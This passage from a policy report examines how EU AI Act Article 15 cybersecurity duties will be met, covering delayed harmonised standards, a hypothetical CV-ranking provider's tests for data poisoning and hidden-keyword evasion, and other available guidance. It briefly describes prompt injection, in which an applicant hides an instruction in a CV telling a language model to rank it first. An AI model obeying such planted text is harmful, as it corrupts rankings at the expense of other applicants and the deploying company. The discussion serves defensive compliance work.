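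The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by April 2025 and later extended the deadline to August 2025. They missed both dates, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that, as an exceptional measure, they would let a draft skip the formal vote if it passes its public enquiry, and would leave any comments from the enquiry for the next version. The first version may therefore contain mistakes that reviewers have already pointed out.

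By late October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems existed. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced it on 19 October. It covers quality management, or how a provider organises its work, but not how well a model must resist an attack.

The standard for Article 15's cybersecurity paragraph, CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), is still a draft. Its enquiry began in May 2026. DIN (2026), the German standards institute, accepted comments until 15 July and charged at least €149.80 for the text. A catalogue entry for the draft lists 12 January 2027 as the publication date. The quality management standard took about a year to go from the start of its enquiry to the Official Journal. At that pace, the cybersecurity standard would appear there around May 2027, and providers would have about seven months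 to apply it.

The process is also hard for outsiders to follow. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) describes a 27 November request that the organisations writing the standards be more open.

Providers may also be able to comply through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. The Omnibus repeats that law's rule that a high-risk system meeting its requirements also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as long as the provider's formal declaration covers them. This would save a company from doing two separate assessments, but it would still have to deal with attacks on the model. The first standard supporting the Cyber Resilience Act came out on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience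 Act*.

### What a recruitment system would have to show

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. It trained the model on old applications that its customers' recruiters had marked as shortlisted or rejected. The National Law Review lists employment among the uses under the December 2027 date. For most uses in Annex III, including this one, the provider carries out the assessment itself and doesn't need an outside body's approval before selling the system.

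The draft standard sets out a sequence of work. The provider describes the system's circumstances, identifies weaknesses and threats, decides which risks matter, chooses measures, tests them and documents the results. For each type of attack, the draft has separate headings for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling it. On poisoning and evasion, the company could provide evidence like this:

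| Question | Evidence the company could produce today | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Who can influence the training data? | A list of sources and a signed record of who labelled each CV | Whether a recruiter labelled some CVs dishonestly |
| How much damage could poisoning do? | Changes in the ranking after 1 percent of the CVs in a test copy are replaced with fakes | The damage from a better-designed attack |
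| Could the company recover? | The time staff need to remove suspect records and restore an earlier model | Whether anyone would notice the attack |
| Do known tricks work? | The share of rejected CVs that reach the shortlist after someone adds hidden keywords | Whether tricks that nobody has tested would work |

Suppose the company adds hidden keywords to 1,000 rejected CVs and 40 of them reach the shortlist. The success rate is 4 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 5 percent. This is a useful measure of how often this trick works on similar CVs. But if an applicant could try 20 different tricks, each with an independent 4 percent chance of success, the probability that at least one would work is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56 percent. The company would therefore learn more from testing adaptive attacks.

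Certified defences don't help much here, because an applicant can rewrite a whole CV. Removing text that a human reader couldn't see would take less effort and completely stop one common trick.

If the product uses a language model to read CVs, an applicant could also hide an instruction in their CV to rank the application first. Article 15 doesn't mention this attack, known as prompt injection, but the draft standard defines it and has a clause on threats to generative models. If the model read each CV separately and had no tools, one applicant couldn't change another's score or steal data. Applicants could still raise their own scores, so the company would need people to check some of the results.

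The draft contains a clause on acceptance criteria, which should specify how good a test result has to be. According to the table of contents, the clause is less than a page long, so it is unlikely to set numerical limits for many kinds of system. The company will probably have to decide for itself whether 4 percent is acceptable and explain its decision.

### The most capable general-purpose models

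The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 55 requires their providers to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and to test the model adversarially to find and reduce systemic risks. These duties are mostly meant to prevent theft of the model and large-scale harm. They do not make the provider responsible for every application built on the model, so the bank would still have to protect its own email assistant from prompt injection.

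EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities started enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

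No harmonised standard exists for these models either, and by October the Commission had not requested one. Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice instead, but the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

### Guidance that engineers can already use

Engineers can use the NIST reference work by Vassilev and colleagues (2025) before the European standard is available. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and describes the known mitigations for each. It is most useful for working out what could go wrong, but it imposes no duties and offers no criteria for deciding which risks a company should accept.

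The UK government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI (2025) is closer to a work plan. Its 13 principles cover a system from design to disposal and include staff training, threat modelling, supply chain security, testing before release and monitoring. The code is voluntary, but it assigns each task to a role, such as the developer or the organisation that runs the system. ETSI, another European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in 2025 and later into a European Standard, EN 304 223. But it is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so following it gives no presumption of conformity.

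| Guidance | What it offers | What it leaves unassured |
|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy | Common terms, attacks and mitigations | Many mitigations rest on experiments, not proofs, and developers should assume that prompt injection can succeed |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Tasks for each role over the life of a system | Some threats have no fix, and developers must tell the organisation running the system about them |
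| Draft prEN 18282 | Measures, tests and documents for each attack in Article 15 | Some techniques are immature, and no set of measures stops every attack |

A team starting now would probably benefit most from the UK code, because many of its tasks are ordinary security work that needs no new research. The Cline and LiteLLM attacks both exploited failures in such ordinary work. The draft European standard leaves conventional cybersecurity out of its scope, and its advice on good software engineering is only a recommendation in an annex. A provider that treated the draft as a complete checklist could test its model thoroughly and still fail to revoke a leaked key.

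### Would a binding duty help?

The best argument for binding rules is that the practitioners interviewed kept assigning security to somebody else. A law can require a company to decide who is responsible and to fund the work. The code for general-purpose models already contains such a rule, Commitment 8. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. A data scientist like P08 could cite a rule like this when asking the security team for help.

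The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model or component for it to agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will give. This requirement doesn't apply to free, open-source components other than general-purpose models, so the recruitment company would itself have to check most of the free software it downloads.

Nobody can make a model resist every attack, but the qualifications in Article 15 largely answer the objection that the law could require this. The draft standard goes further and allows a provider to replace a measure that is "not reasonably attainable" with another one, if the provider justifies the choice in its technical documentation.

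This flexibility also increases the danger that companies will produce paperwork instead of security. A provider could run a weak attack, report high robust accuracy and file a well-written justification. Peer reviewers accepted many image defences on such evidence, and an inspector with less time and expertise might do the same. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in a survey of 20 years of research on attacks and defences, note that regulations and standards provide no direct technical assurance of robustness. They can only require someone to check for it. Inspectors could reduce the danger by asking for the attack code as well as the results, or by running their own attacks on a sample of products.

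No provider has had to comply with Article 15 yet, so there is no evidence on whether it raises adoption. The postponement suggests that Serban and colleagues' two explanations, legislation and the limited applicability of research, are connected, because a lack of usable technical guidance helped delay the legislation.

Banks could provide a fairly good test of whether Article 15 improves security. From December 2027, it will cover their credit models but not their fraud filters, although the same bank runs both. If researchers ask both teams about their security practices now and in 2029, a larger improvement among the credit teams would be evidence that the law made a difference. The researchers would have to look at new or redesigned credit models, since older ones can stay exempt, and they should test the models as well as count the documents.
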